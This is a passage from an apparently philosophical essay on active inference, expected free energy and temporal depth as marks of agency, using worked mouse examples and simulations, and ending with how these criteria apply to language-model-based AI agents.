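Ignoring the rustle and jumping to certainty are equally bad. Bayes' rule gives the best belief, 80%, and its free energy equals the surprise of hearing the rustle, −ln 0.5 = 0.69. No other belief has a lower free energy, so the mouse could reduce it further only by acting, which could lead to a less surprising observation.

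### The dark room

If animals act to avoid surprise, they should apparently find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss this objection through a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

The standard reply is that surprise is relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes minimising surprise as such from minimising it given a particular model, which includes expectations from evolution and learning. A mouse in an empty hole can predict the darkness perfectly, but it will get hungrier, and its model gives a low probability to being very hungry. A long stay in the dark is therefore surprising for a mouse or a human, though *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that it might not be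 for a bat.

This reply shows that the theory doesn't imply that we should all sit in the dark, but it would fit any behavior. Whatever an animal seeks, one can say afterwards that it expected to find it. *The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room as a cluster of worries, one of which is whether a theory this general still has empirical content. Calling the expectations "optimistic", as some defenders do, doesn't help, because an animal that sought out dark rooms would also be acting on its expectations, as *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* points out. The reply would be more convincing if researchers estimated an animal's expectations in one task and used them to predict its behavior in another.

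The expectations also have to resist correction. A mouse that is often hungry has plenty of evidence that hunger is normal, but if it came to expect hunger, it would have no error left to make it look for food. The philosopher Colin Klein has argued that this makes it hard to explain how we learn what is worth wanting. Someone who acts on the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" has to keep it through long periods of thirst, but should abandon it on learning that the water is contaminated. The prediction could not include every such exception, because there would be no end to them.

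### Scoring the future

More fundamentally, variational free energy can't compare possible actions because it requires an observation that has already occurred. While the mouse sits outside the burrows, it has one current observation and one set of beliefs, so its free energy has a single value whatever it does next. To choose, it has to predict what it would observe under each option and score those predictions. Active inference calls each possible course of action a *policy*, which differs from the usual sense of the word.

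The score is the *expected free energy*, G:

G(policy) = − expected information gain − expected log preference

Information gain is how far an observation would move the system's beliefs about the hidden state, measured by D. The preferences are a probability distribution over observations, in which preferred observations are more probable. The system favours the policy with the lowest G, so it seeks both information and the outcomes it prefers.

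Suppose one burrow now holds food and the other the weasel, and the mouse again considers both arrangements equally likely. Its log preferences are 0 for food, −1 for finding nothing and −4 for meeting the weasel. Food is therefore e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as the weasel under its preferences. (Strictly, these three probabilities add up to more than 1. Correcting this would add 0.33 to the score of every step and change no comparison between plans of equal length.)

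The mouse can look into the burrows from a safe distance, enter one of them or wait:

- If it looks, it gets nothing to eat, which costs 1, but it learns which burrow is which. That is worth ln 2 = 0.69 nats, so the score is 1 − 0.69 = 0.31.
- If it waits, it gets nothing and learns nothing, so the score is 1.
- If it enters a burrow at random, it has an even chance of food or the weasel, at an average cost of 2. It also finds out which burrow is which, so the score is 2 − 0.69 = 1.31.

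Looking is best, although it never leads directly to food. If the score counted only preferences, looking and waiting would both score 1, and a mouse that considered only its next step would have no reason to look.

One can also divide expected free energy into *risk*, the distance between the predicted future and the preferred one, and *ambiguity*, the uncertainty about what one will observe that would remain even if one knew the hidden state. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) illustrates ambiguity with someone who has lost their keys at night and first searches under a streetlight, where they can see whether the keys are there.

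### Plans that depend on what happens

The advantage of looking is larger over two steps if the mouse can plan to use what it learns. This assumes that a mouse that enters a burrow on the first step has to stay there for the second.

| Plan | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then enter the burrow with food | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Look, then wait whatever it saw | 0.31 | 1 | 1.31 |
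| Wait twice | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Look, then go left whatever it saw | 0.31 | 2 | 2.31 |
| Enter at random and stay | 1.31 | 2 | 3.31 |

Only the first plan makes the second action depend on what the mouse sees. The others are fixed sequences, and the best of these is to look and then stay outside, as if the mouse would forget what it had seen. "Look, then go left" scores even worse than not moving at all, because half the time it leads the mouse to a weasel that it knows is there. (These totals count the information once. A scheme that scored each step separately from the mouse's present beliefs would count it again on entering the burrow.)

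Most early active inference models chose between fixed sequences of actions. In *Sophisticated Inference*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020) replaced these with a search through what the system would believe after each possible observation. An action's score is its own expected free energy plus the average score of the actions that would follow, taken over the observations it might lead to. They call a planner *sophisticated* if it predicts what it would believe after acting as well as what would happen.

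A mouse that makes fixed plans can still get the food if it plans again after looking. The difference between this mouse and a sophisticated one matters when looking is unpleasant. Suppose the lookout is cold, with a log preference of −2. Looking then scores 2 − 0.69 = 1.31, where lower is better, so a mouse that considers only one step will wait instead, at a score of 1. A sophisticated mouse adds the second step, which scores 0 after looking, and compares a total of 1.31 with 2 for waiting twice, so it looks despite the cold.

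Friston and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a rat in the kind of T-shaped maze that Wilson and colleagues used, with a cue that was right 95% of the time. Each of the 32 trials allowed two moves. The reward was always on the left after the first couple of trials, so the rat could eventually do without the cue. A rat that looked two moves ahead went confidently to the cue until trial 16. A rat that looked one move ahead also used the cue, but less confidently, and started going straight for the reward sooner, at trial 10. But when the cue became mildly unpleasant, the first rat still used it, while the second stayed in the centre and never got the reward.

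In another simulation, a rat moved around a grid of 64 squares, some of which gave mild shocks. When it planned up to three moves ahead, it got stuck behind a barrier near its target, because every way around first led away from the target. When it planned four moves ahead, it took the shortest path.

The team also removed the target and gave the rat no knowledge of where the shocks were. Driven only by curiosity and a dislike of shocks, it visited nearly every square in 64 moves. Without the information term, it went back to its safe starting square after one move and stayed there, like the animal in the dark room. These simulations show that the information term can produce exploration, but they are not evidence that real rats calculate it.

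### Are preferences still desires?

The mouse's preference for food is a probability distribution, just like its belief that the food is equally likely to be in either burrow. Some defenders of predictive processing conclude that desires are a kind of belief. The philosopher Andy Clark, for example, treats desires as predictions of what we would observe if we acted in a certain way, and he thinks more precise predictions move us more strongly. If this is right, the standard theory of action, on which an action requires both a belief and a desire, needs substantial revision.

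Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, argue that this conclusion conflates two theories. They agree that what they call *optimistic* predictive processing, in which stubborn expectations drive action, does not treat desires as separate states. The version based on expected free energy, which they call *preference* predictive processing, does. It is "Humean", after David Hume, because it explains an action by both a belief and a desire.

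Their evidence is the structure of the models. Programmers usually store beliefs about the world in two tables, A for what the agent observes in each state and B for how actions change the state. They store preferences in a third table, C. Suppose an agent prefers to see red but finds only blue wherever it goes. It updates table A and correctly concludes that it lives in a blue world, but table C stays the same, so it still prefers red. An optimistic agent would have to keep expecting red despite what it sees.

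Whether a probability distribution works as a belief or a desire depends on its role in choosing actions. Similarly, a shopping list and a receipt may name the same items, but if the contents of the bag don't match the receipt, the receipt is wrong, while if they don't match the list, the shopper has made a mistake. A defender of the belief-only view can point out that table C still contains probabilities, which the technical literature calls "prior beliefs". Junker and colleagues reply along these lines that "belief" in this literature only means a probability distribution.

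They are right about models with a separate table C, provided that learning keeps preferences separate from beliefs. If an agent came to prefer whatever it observed most often, the one in the blue world would eventually want blue, and its preferences would follow its beliefs. Separate preferences also explain the contaminated water case, since the thirsty person can keep their beliefs about thirst and stop preferring that water. But prediction is then no longer the only basic ingredient of the mind. Junker and colleagues conclude that predictive processing can't explain everything about action with beliefs alone.

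### Does the score follow from the principle?

Expected free energy matters to theories of agency partly because it is supposed to follow from the free energy principle, according to which any system that maintains its own existence can be described as minimising variational free energy. If it did follow, explaining curiosity and planning would require no further assumption.

Millidge and colleagues reconstruct the usual argument. An agent that minimises free energy must expect its own actions to keep free energy low, since otherwise it would choose actions that raise it and would not be such an agent. It doesn't know its future observations, so it has to minimise the free energy it expects. The weak point is the last step, because there is more than one way to extend free energy into the future. They compare two:

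free energy of the future = E[ ln q(s | o) − ln p̃(o, s) ]

expected free energy = E[ ln q(s | π) − ln p̃(o, s) ]

Here π is the policy and p̃ is the generative model with the preferences built in. The first formula uses the beliefs the system will have after the observation, as variational free energy does, while the second uses the beliefs it has beforehand. Subtracting the information gain from the first formula, which is the more natural extension of variational free energy, gives the second, which is expected free energy.

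Adding the 0.69 nats back raises the mouse's score for looking to 1, the same as for waiting, so its curiosity disappears. Millidge and colleagues go further and say that the free energy of the future discourages exploration. When they divide it into accuracy and complexity, information gain adds to it, just as the mouse's change of mind about the weasel added complexity. They also show that the free energy of the future is never lower than the expected surprise, whereas expected free energy is normally below it. Reducing expected free energy can therefore widen the gap between it and expected surprise, which is the quantity the principle is about.

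They propose a third score, based on the distance between the future a system predicts and the one it desires. This score keeps the information term and becomes ordinary variational free energy once the observation is known. They don't conclude that anyone should stop using expected free energy, and they leave open which score, if any, the free energy principle requires.

Da Costa and colleagues instead derive expected free energy from an assumption about physics. They call an agent *precise* if a sufficiently detailed history of its surroundings determines everything it observes and does. For example, if the mouse always leaves footprints, an observer can tell from them which burrow it entered. They prove that, for a precise agent, the expected free energy of a course of action equals minus the logarithm of its probability, so the courses of action with the lowest expected free energy are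 the most likely.

The proof is valid, but it depends on what counts as a preference. Here, the agent's preferences are defined as the probabilities of the various courses of events before its action is specified. Suppose the mouse enters the left burrow 75% of the time, and its footprints are the only relevant feature of its surroundings. Footprints on the left then have a probability of 0.75 overall and 1 if it goes left. The expected free energy of going left is ln 1 − ln 0.75 = 0.29, and that of going right is ln 1 − ln 0.25 = 1.39. Going left has the lower, and so better, score only because the mouse usually goes left. This definition also implies that someone who misses the bus most mornings prefers to miss it.

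The two papers are therefore compatible. The first shows that expected free energy is not simply variational free energy extended into the future, and the second shows that a large class of systems can be described as minimising expected free energy. Planning requires a system to calculate expected free energy before it acts, and describing a system this way doesn't show that it does so.

### Comparison with reinforcement learning

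Active inference is easy to distinguish from model-free reinforcement learning, which involves no planning. In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023) discuss an experiment in which brain cells in a dish learned to play the video game Pong. Nobody knows what such cells find rewarding, so the experimenters couldn't reward them and instead delivered unpredictable noise whenever they missed the ball. Friston and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can't explain the result, whereas a theory on which cells avoid surprise predicted it. A sceptic could answer that the noise may have worked as a punishment, which a reinforcement learner would also learn to avoid.

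Active inference differs much less from model-based reinforcement learning. A reward-maximising mouse that makes contingent plans also looks before it enters a burrow. If we count only its preferences and not information gain, the penalty is 1 for looking and then choosing, 2 for waiting twice, and 4 for entering at random and staying. The mouse looks because the information will be useful, so it doesn't need a separate term for curiosity. *Sophisticated Inference* acknowledges a close relation to Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning, which also plans by predicting how the agent's beliefs will change.

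Contingent plans matter for maximising reward too. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, cite a proof that the sophisticated scheme finds the best policy over any finite horizon, while the standard scheme is guaranteed to do so only for a single step. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) explains that the standard scheme falls short because its later actions don't depend on what the system has observed by then. It also notes that the proof concerns a limiting case where preferences become so strong that information matters only as a means to satisfying them.

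Outside that limit, the two approaches differ in how they value useless information. Suppose the mouse knows where the food is, and a hollow log contains a beetle of one of two equally likely species. The species makes no difference to the mouse. Looking into the log scores 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, so the mouse prefers food, at 0, but would rather inspect the beetle than wait. With eight equally likely species, the information is worth ln 8 = 2.08 nats and the score falls to −1.08, so the mouse looks at the beetle before it eats, whereas a reward maximiser would go straight to the food.

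Curiosity of this kind may be useful when one can't tell in advance what will matter, and reinforcement learning researchers often add a bonus for it. Active inference includes it from the start, but someone still has to decide how much to value information relative to food. If finding nothing had a log preference of −3 instead of −1, the log with eight species would score 0.92 and the mouse would eat first.

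Da Costa and colleagues argue that active inference is the more general framework, because one can rewrite any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions as an active inference agent with suitable predictions and preferences. The translation is also easy in the other direction for ordinary rewards, since *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) notes that one can treat a reward as one more thing the system observes. But as with goals, finding preferences that fit a system's behaviour is weak evidence about how the system works. To test whether a real mouse is curious in the way the theory predicts, an experimenter would have to estimate how much the mouse values food and then observe how it responds when offered a beetle.

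## Temporal depth as the mark of an agent in active inference

The free energy principle covers much more than agents. Friston (2018), in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, compares a drop of oil in a cup of water with a drop of ink. The oil drop holds together, so someone who comes back every three minutes can still measure it, but the ink spreads out until there is nothing left to measure. Friston argues that anything that keeps returning to a limited set of states behaves as if it were minimising surprise, because it moves towards the states it usually occupies. This includes the oil drop as well as animals, though he admits the drop is not very interesting. Even natural selection counts as a kind of inference, in which each type of organism is a hypothesis about what can survive in a certain environment.

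So if oil drops aren't agents, minimising free energy can't be what makes something an agent. Several defenders of active inference have added a requirement about *temporal depth* (also called temporal thickness), which is how far a system's generative model extends into the past and future.

### Viruses and vegans

According to Friston, a virus and a vegan both persist and can both be said to make inferences in this broad sense, but only the vegan can infer the consequences of her actions. Consequences come after actions, so a system can infer them only if its model extends into the future. The model must also extend into the past, because the present has to lie somewhere within the period it covers. A system with such a model can simulate the future that would follow each action it might take and choose the action with the least surprising outcome. Friston suggests that one could call such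 systems agents.

This also explains why natural selection is not an agent, even if it is a kind of inference. Natural selection acts on variants that already exist, and the less successful ones die out, whereas an agent compares possible actions in its model and carries out only one.

The requirement concerns the system's own actions, so a climate model does not meet it, however long its forecast. A climate model lacks *counterfactual depth*, which is how far a model covers the consequences of actions the system could take but may not. Friston points out that looking further ahead increases the number of possible futures. A mouse with three options at every step has three courses of action over one step and 81 over four.

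Friston argues convincingly that a system needs a model of the future to infer the consequences of its actions, but he doesn't show that it must infer them in order to act. He adds that a system whose actions did not minimise surprise could not exist, but this concerns what the actions achieve, not how the system chooses them. The model-free mouse that learned to go down the long corridor for ten crumbs keeps itself fed without a model of the future. Friston's proposal is a definition, so it should be judged by how well it separates agents from non-agents.

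One of his ways of distinguishing systems with deep models from those with shallow ones is misleading. He says they differ in how long they take to return to the same state. He has a latte in the park every morning and goes to midnight mass every Christmas, whereas a virus is unlikely to last a year. But an oak comes into leaf every spring for centuries, and as far as anyone knows it has no model of what would happen if it didn't.

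One can accept Friston's definition of an agent without accepting his claims about consciousness. He thinks it plausible to call agents conscious because they have beliefs about what it is like to act, and he links the depth of a person's model to their level of consciousness. Unconscious people show only reflexes, which deal with the here and now, and he suggests that our models get deeper as we wake and shallower as we fall asleep. But even if unconscious people never plan, it doesn't follow that everything that plans is conscious. A chess program works out the consequences of its own moves, and few people would call it conscious for that reason.

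### Two accounts of a bacterium

In 2018, Michael Kirchhoff and colleagues drew a similar distinction between *mere* and *adaptive* active inference. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, explain mere active inference with two pendulums hanging from the same beam. Each affects the other by shaking the beam, until they swing in step. One can describe each pendulum as inferring the other's motion, but neither can change how they interact. A system capable of adaptive active inference can change its interactions, because it chooses between sequences of actions by their expected free energy.

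Their example is a bacterium that Alexander Tschantz and colleagues simulated. It learns how running and tumbling change the concentrations it senses. It tumbles when it expects little benefit from running, learns the effects of tumbling as it does so, and runs again once running looks more valuable. On this account, even a bacterium could count as adaptive.

Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, describe a bacterium that does nothing of the kind. It is the simplest of three imaginary creatures, all loosely based on *E. coli*:

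- The simplest creature expects to be surrounded by food. It keeps swimming while its surroundings get closer to this expectation and tumbles when they get further from it. It can't tell a real decline from a chance fluctuation, so it sometimes tumbles out of a good patch.
- The *hierarchical* creature has an internal clock and a model with several levels, the higher ones tracking slower changes. The liquid it lives in gets thicker on cold nights, which makes swimming more expensive, so it learns to do its most costly chemical work by day. It winds down in the evening even if the temperature has not yet fallen.
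- The *counterfactual* creature can also work out what would happen if it acted differently. If sunlight dries up patches of food, it can simulate tumbling in a sunny world and in a dull one, and find that tumbling is riskier in the sun. It may then stay in the shade even as the food there declines.

Corcoran and colleagues think that cognition begins with the counterfactual creature, because it can disengage from the present. The hierarchical creature prepares for the night, but it doesn't compare the actions it could take. If someone moved it from a European winter to an Australian summer, it would take a long time to readjust and would behave poorly in the meantime. Limanowski and Friston (2018) make much the same distinction in *‘Seeing the Dark’*. The higher levels of a model can represent slow, stable features of the world, but temporal thickness in their sense is how far ahead someone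 can project their own course of action.

However, Corcoran and colleagues call all three creatures agents. They draw the line where cognition begins, not where agency does, so one could agree with them that the bacterium lacks cognition and still count it as an agent.

A simulation can succeed without showing how a real bacterium chooses its movements. In the two accounts, one bacterium calculates expected free energy and the other follows a fixed rule, yet both tend to swim towards food. Kiverstein and colleagues conclude from the simulation that free energy models can describe a minimal form of agency. This is a reasonable claim about the models, but evidence from bacteria is needed to tell whether a real one works out the consequences of its movements. If an experimenter could reverse the effects of the two movements, so that tumbling kept the bacterium on course and running turned it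 around, a bacterium that never swapped them would fit the fixed rule better. One that did swap them might have a model of the future, but it might also have relearned by trial and error.

### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, Friston and colleagues distinguish three kinds of behaviour by how a system chooses its actions.

| Behaviour | How the system chooses | Suggested examples |
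|---|---|---|
| Reactive | By reflex, set point or stored value | Thermostats, model-free learners |
| Sentient | By predicting what it would observe after each action | Perhaps insects |
| Intentional | By prediction, and also by working back from a goal | Perhaps mammals |

A sentient system prefers certain observations, such as the taste of food. An intentional system also aims for a hidden state of the world, such as being in a certain place. It uses *backward induction*, working from the goal back to the present, to rule out actions that would not bring it closer to that state.

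Suppose a mouse is in chamber A of a burrow with five chambers. Tunnels connect A with B, A with C, C with D, and D with E. There is food in E. Only a thin wall separates E from B, so B smells more strongly of food than C does. The mouse can stay where it is or move to a connected chamber, and it plans its route as follows:

1. It starts with the goal, E.
2. It finds every chamber from which it could be in E after one step. These are D and E.
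3. It finds every chamber from which it could be in D or E after one step. These are C, D and E.
4. It repeats this until the list includes the chamber it is in now. The next list is A, C, D and E, so the food is three steps away.
5. It goes back to the previous list, which was C, D and E, and rules out every chamber that is not on it. The only move left is to C.

A mouse that followed the smell would go to B, which is a dead end.

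In the model, the score of an action becomes G + H, where G is its expected free energy and H is a large penalty if it leads to a state the system has ruled out. Among the remaining actions, the system still favors those that are informative or lead to outcomes it prefers. The calculation is quick because each step checks only whether a move is possible, not how probable each result is.

The method needs a precise goal and reliable knowledge of which moves are possible. Friston and colleagues accept that, by their definition, a baby can't act intentionally, because its model of the world is not precise enough. This is strange, since a baby reaching for a toy seems to be a simple case of intentional action.

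### Pong, a maze and the Tower of Hanoi

Friston and colleagues compared simulated agents with and without a goal state. One task was a simple version of Pong on a 5-by-6 grid of squares. At each time step the ball moved one square diagonally, and the agent could move a one-square-wide paddle left or right. The agent had 30 sensory channels, one per square. Whenever it missed the ball, all the channels received random input.

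The agent without a goal state began with no information about what any state would look like or about its control of the paddle. It missed the ball until about step 150, but by step 512, after roughly two minutes of simulated time, it had produced rallies of up to seven hits. It received no reward for hitting the ball. It had learned that misses lead to unpredictable input, which raises expected free energy, so it chose movements that avoided misses.

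The agent did worse on a board of 8 by 4 squares, where the ball travels further sideways and comes back sooner. Its rallies were never longer than four hits, because it could avoid a miss only when one was imminent, and by then the paddle was often too far away. Friston and colleagues then gave the agent a goal, to reach any state in which the paddle hits the ball. It had rallies of four to six hits after about a minute and played fluently after about three minutes.

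A rule that simply keeps the paddle under the ball can also play Pong well. The paddle can move sideways as fast as the ball, so if the rule responded without delay, it would never miss once the paddle had caught up. Friston and colleagues mention this strategy and note that their agent did not adopt it. By their definitions, the rule would be reactive, like a thermostat, yet it would beat the sentient agent on both boards. How well a system plays Pong is therefore poor evidence of which kind of behaviour it shows.

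In another task, an agent explored a maze of black and white squares for 256 steps, trying new squares before returning to old ones. Friston and colleagues then gave it a target location. It took a short cut across one black square when its dislike of them was mild, but found a route of about 20 steps that avoided them all when the dislike was stronger. An agent can therefore combine a goal state with preferences about how to reach it.

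The clearest difference appeared in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player rearranges objects on pegs to match a target. This version had four balls on three pegs, which allows 360 arrangements. Each agent had 100 problems and up to 12 moves for each. The agent without a goal state preferred to observe balls in their target positions, so it could progress by making the arrangement look more like the target. It solved problems that needed up to four moves but failed those that needed five or more, presumably because longer problems more often require moving a ball that is already in the right place. The agent with a goal state solved all 100 problems.

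Both agents looked only one step ahead when they compared actions. Measuring agency by the depth of this forward search would rate them equally, although the agent with a goal state could solve problems that the other could not. Before it moved, that agent could plan by working backward through as many as 64 moves within milliseconds. Lookahead depth should count the steps a planner works through in either direction, and by that standard the agent with a goal state looked much further ahead.

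The temporal depth of the model is harder to determine because it depends on how the system uses the model. The agents' knowledge of the puzzle consisted of which arrangements could follow which in a single move. Applied once, this knowledge covers only one step into the future, but a system that applies it repeatedly can predict any number of steps ahead.

Backward induction also resembles model-free learning in that both spread values back from the goal one step at a time. But the model-free mouse had to walk down the corridor many times before the value of the crumbs reached the fork, while the agent in the Tower of Hanoi did it all in its model before the first move. If the agent learned that one of the moves was no longer possible, it could work out a new solution at once. This ability to work out new consequences is closer to what Friston means by an agent than any particular number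 of steps is.

### Neurons in a dish

The Pong simulations imitate Brett Kagan and colleagues' experiment with brain cells in a dish, published in 2022. Some electrodes stimulated the cells according to the positions of the ball and paddle, while others recorded the cells' activity, which moved the paddle. Short rallies began after a few minutes.

Kagan and colleagues described this behaviour as sentient, and Balci and colleagues objected to the word in 2023. In ordinary use, a sentient creature can feel things such as pain, and short rallies of Pong are no evidence of that. Friston, Kagan and colleagues say they use the word only for appropriate responses to sensory input that go beyond mere reaction, and they leave open whether this has anything to do with experience. That claim is much more modest, but if "sentient" only means that a system predicts the consequences of its actions, it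 would be clearer to say so.

Even the modest claim needs more evidence. The simulation shows that a system that predicts consequences and avoids unpredictable input can produce short rallies, but so might a model-free learner that treated the noise after a miss as a punishment. The simulated agent also did not have to discover the structure of its world, because its model already contained a fixed cycle of 40 states and a separate variable with three settings for the paddle, though it did have to learn what these looked like.

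Friston and colleagues suggest that the cells were sentient but not intentional, because they never played as fluently as the simulated agent with a goal state. This is a weak argument, since a network of cells could play badly for many other reasons, such as getting too little information about the ball from the electrodes.

### What the labels rule out

Friston and colleagues say that reinforcement learning can explain neither sentient nor intentional behaviour. For model-free learning this is true by definition, because they classify anything that acts on stored values as reactive. A model-free program could play StarCraft better than any human and still belong in the same category as a thermostat. Classifying systems by how they choose actions is reasonable, but then the low ranking of model-free learners is not evidence of what they can do.

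Model-based reinforcement learning is harder to exclude. Backward induction comes from dynamic programming, a standard method of planning with a model. A reward-maximising program given the possible moves and a reward for reaching the target arrangement could solve the Tower of Hanoi the same way. Friston and colleagues answer that a reward is different from a goal defined as a state of the world, and that rewards and costs played no part in their agent's success at Pong. They compare setting its goal to telling a child what one expects of her. But the researchers had to choose the states in which the paddle hits the ball as the goal, so it came from outside the agent, just as it does when a designer chooses what to reward in a reinforcement learner.

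### Having something at stake

Critics who think that agency requires a living body are also mainly concerned with where the goal comes from. Nave contrasts a bacterium with the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, which is a good test of temporal depth because it forecasts demand. By Friston's definition, the control centre is an agent if its model also covers how each response would affect the voltage, while a bacterium that follows a fixed rule is not an agent.

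Nave reaches the opposite verdict, because only the bacterium would fall apart if its activity stopped. Nave also objects to treating a return to a stable state as the pursuit of a goal. A pushed pendulum eventually hangs straight down again, and making the return more complicated does not obviously make it striving.

A defender of active inference can reply that an organism's preferences are not arbitrary, because they reflect the states in which it can survive. As Corcoran and colleagues put it, dry land is very surprising for a fish, which will die unless it gets back to the water. This reply works for fish, but the theory describes the oil drop in similar terms, as something that keeps returning to its usual states. Temporal depth concerns how a system compares outcomes, so it doesn't explain why any of them is good or bad for the system.

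Kiverstein and colleagues accept much of this criticism and say that the free energy principle needs the enactive tradition to explain how anything can matter to a system. But, like Barandiaran and colleagues, they allow self-sustaining habits, such as smoking or drinking coffee in the morning, to take the place of metabolism. Following a suggestion by Ezequiel Di Paolo, they propose building robots that acquire such habits. A situation would be good or bad for such a robot depending on whether it helped keep the habits going.

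They think habits could also help with a problem that planning creates. An agent always has more possible actions than it can evaluate, so it needs a way to decide which ones to consider. In most active inference models, a programmer avoids this problem by supplying a short list of options. Planning further ahead makes the problem worse, since the number of possible courses of action multiplies with every step. An agent with habits would already treat some features of its situation as relevant. This is plausible for familiar situations but less so for new ones, where planning is most useful.

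Kiverstein and colleagues suggest giving each process in a self-sustaining network its own Markov blanket, so that the active states of one process keep another in the sensory states it needs. They say the formal models remain to be built, and critics doubt that they can be. Aguilera and colleagues studied a class of simple systems and argued that the mathematics of the free energy principle applies only if system and environment influence each other symmetrically. Barandiaran and colleagues, by contrast, require an agent to be the active source of its interaction with the environment. Di Paolo and colleagues argue that an organism's history changes it permanently, as in metamorphosis, whereas a system that always returns to the same steady state keeps no trace of its past.

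Kiverstein and colleagues reply that the models are idealisations. A real organism can depart from their assumptions for a while and still conform to them on average over a long time. This is a fair defence of using the models, since scientists often use idealised models successfully. But the reply weakens the case for identifying agents by how well such a model fits. The enactive tradition says that asymmetry and a lasting history distinguish an agent, and if the reply is right, these appear when the system departs from the model's assumptions.

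### How much depth is enough

Friston does not say how far into the future a model must extend. Limanowski and Friston treat temporal thickness as a matter of degree and associate it with degrees of consciousness. If degrees of agency worked the same way, a person would be more of an agent when planning for retirement than when catching a falling cup. Temporal thickness is a useful description of how far ahead the person is thinking, but it is odd to say that catching the cup makes them less of an agent.

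Corcoran and colleagues draw the line at whether a system can consider alternatives to what is happening now, rather than at a particular number of steps. This line is difficult to apply because "model" has such a broad meaning in the theory. They hold that every organism embodies a model of its surroundings, and they describe even their simplest creature as choosing between two policies. One could read its rule, "tumble when things get worse", as a prediction that tumbling will help or as a reflex.

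They are also wary of matching their three creatures to real species. Actual *E. coli* combine information from several senses, change their behaviour with the context and show signs of a daily rhythm, so even a bacterium may be more sophisticated than the simplest of the three. Their evidence for the ability to consider alternatives includes the experiments on food-storing jays and on ravens that saved a tool for later. But Lind's simulation reproduced the main raven results with a model-free learner, which Friston and colleagues would class as reactive.

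## What the criteria say about current AI systems

A language model's fluent text, like a raven's choice of a stone, could come from planning or from stored associations. Researchers cannot easily find out what led to the raven's choice, but they can investigate the model by reading its internal activity, changing it and checking whether the output changes too.

### What engineers now mean by "agent"

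*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that "AI agent" still has no standard definition. It notes that OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which is broad enough to nearly include dishwashers. Anthropic's definition requires a language model that directs its own process and tool use. This excludes dishwashers, but also humans and all other agents without a language model. That exclusion is not a flaw if the aim is to describe a type of product.

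Lassiter and Bent collect tests for AI agents and sort them by Bent's five dimensions. Many of these tests measure how well a system performs, not whether it is an agent. For robots that find their way to a target, a common score is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, or zero if the robot fails. A robot that travels 20 metres when the shortest path is 15 metres scores 0.75. A toy car might score higher with a skilful child steering it by remote control, so a high score does not show that a system is an agent.

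*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes a language model alone, which keeps nothing after it replies, from an agent, which runs the model in a loop and keeps a record as it goes. Agents in Foster's sense persist, decide when to act, pursue goals and work in surroundings they have no full description of beforehand.

Foster considers these systems new because they generate courses of action rather than only executing ones a designer wrote. A Kubernetes operator, a program that manages software running on many computers, compares the actual state with the desired one and applies known corrections, much like a thermostat. A system built on a language model can take a goal in ordinary English and produce a new plan. Foster concedes that the trained network is a fixed function, so the same system executes a fixed rule at one level of description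 and generates plans at another. A chess program also finds lines of play that nobody wrote down, but it falls outside Foster's class because a programmer supplied the rules. This distinction makes sense as an account of what has changed in computing, but it would be an odd general test for agency.

Like Dung, and like Chan and colleagues, Chai and Railton (2025) treat agency as a matter of degree in *Agency in Humans and AI*. They list seven capacities: representing the situation, having goals, assigning expected values to actions, deciding, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and a robot vacuum that maps a room score low on these capacities, but Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that they are agents. A program that recognises handwritten digits does not usually count as an agent, because it takes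 no action beyond classifying.

### The network, the character and the running system

A language model with tools offers at least three candidates for agency: the trained network, the character it voices, and the whole running system.

The network is a fixed set of numbers and a rule for applying them. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The network therefore affects what it will "sense" later, as Franklin and Graesser require, but only because its output becomes part of its next input. If we count the program as part of the system, nothing new reaches the system from outside between the prompt and the end of the reply.

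The character is the speaker in the text, such as a helpful assistant. One network can write both sides of an argument between a landlord and a tenant, and each speaker may consistently pursue their own goal. The landlord's goal of raising the rent is therefore not enough to show that the network has that goal. A goal that appeared whichever character the network was voicing would be better evidence about the network. A character also has a weak claim to a boundary of its own. Each sentence in character makes another more likely, somewhat as a habit sustains itself, but a user can end the character by asking for the next answer in a different voice.

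The running system includes the network, the tools, any memory files and the program that connects them. It meets more of the criteria than the other two candidates, since it can change a file, observe the result and keep a record for later use. Its boundary is also the least familiar of the three, because one network can serve thousands of running systems at once, and one running system can use several networks, such as one that proposes a plan and another that carries it out. An engineer can also replace the network halfway through a project while keeping the memory and the written goal.

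Whether an AI system counts as adapting depends on whether the candidate agent is the frozen network or the running system. Suppose someone changes a tool so that the command "delete" moves files to an archive. The network's weights stay the same, so by Kenton and colleagues' definition it has not changed its policy. But a running system that reads the new manual, or detects that its disk is still full, may start using a different command. Researchers should study the running system to predict what will happen to the files, and the network to learn what a thousand such systems have in common.

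### Whether language models use the abilities they have

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. This separates effort from skill. A poor archer who aims carefully can be fully goal-directed by this definition, whereas maximum entropy goal-directedness would give a lower score to an archer who often missed. Their measure is

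goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

The tasks involve building towers from three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10% of the block's height, so several measurements are better than one.

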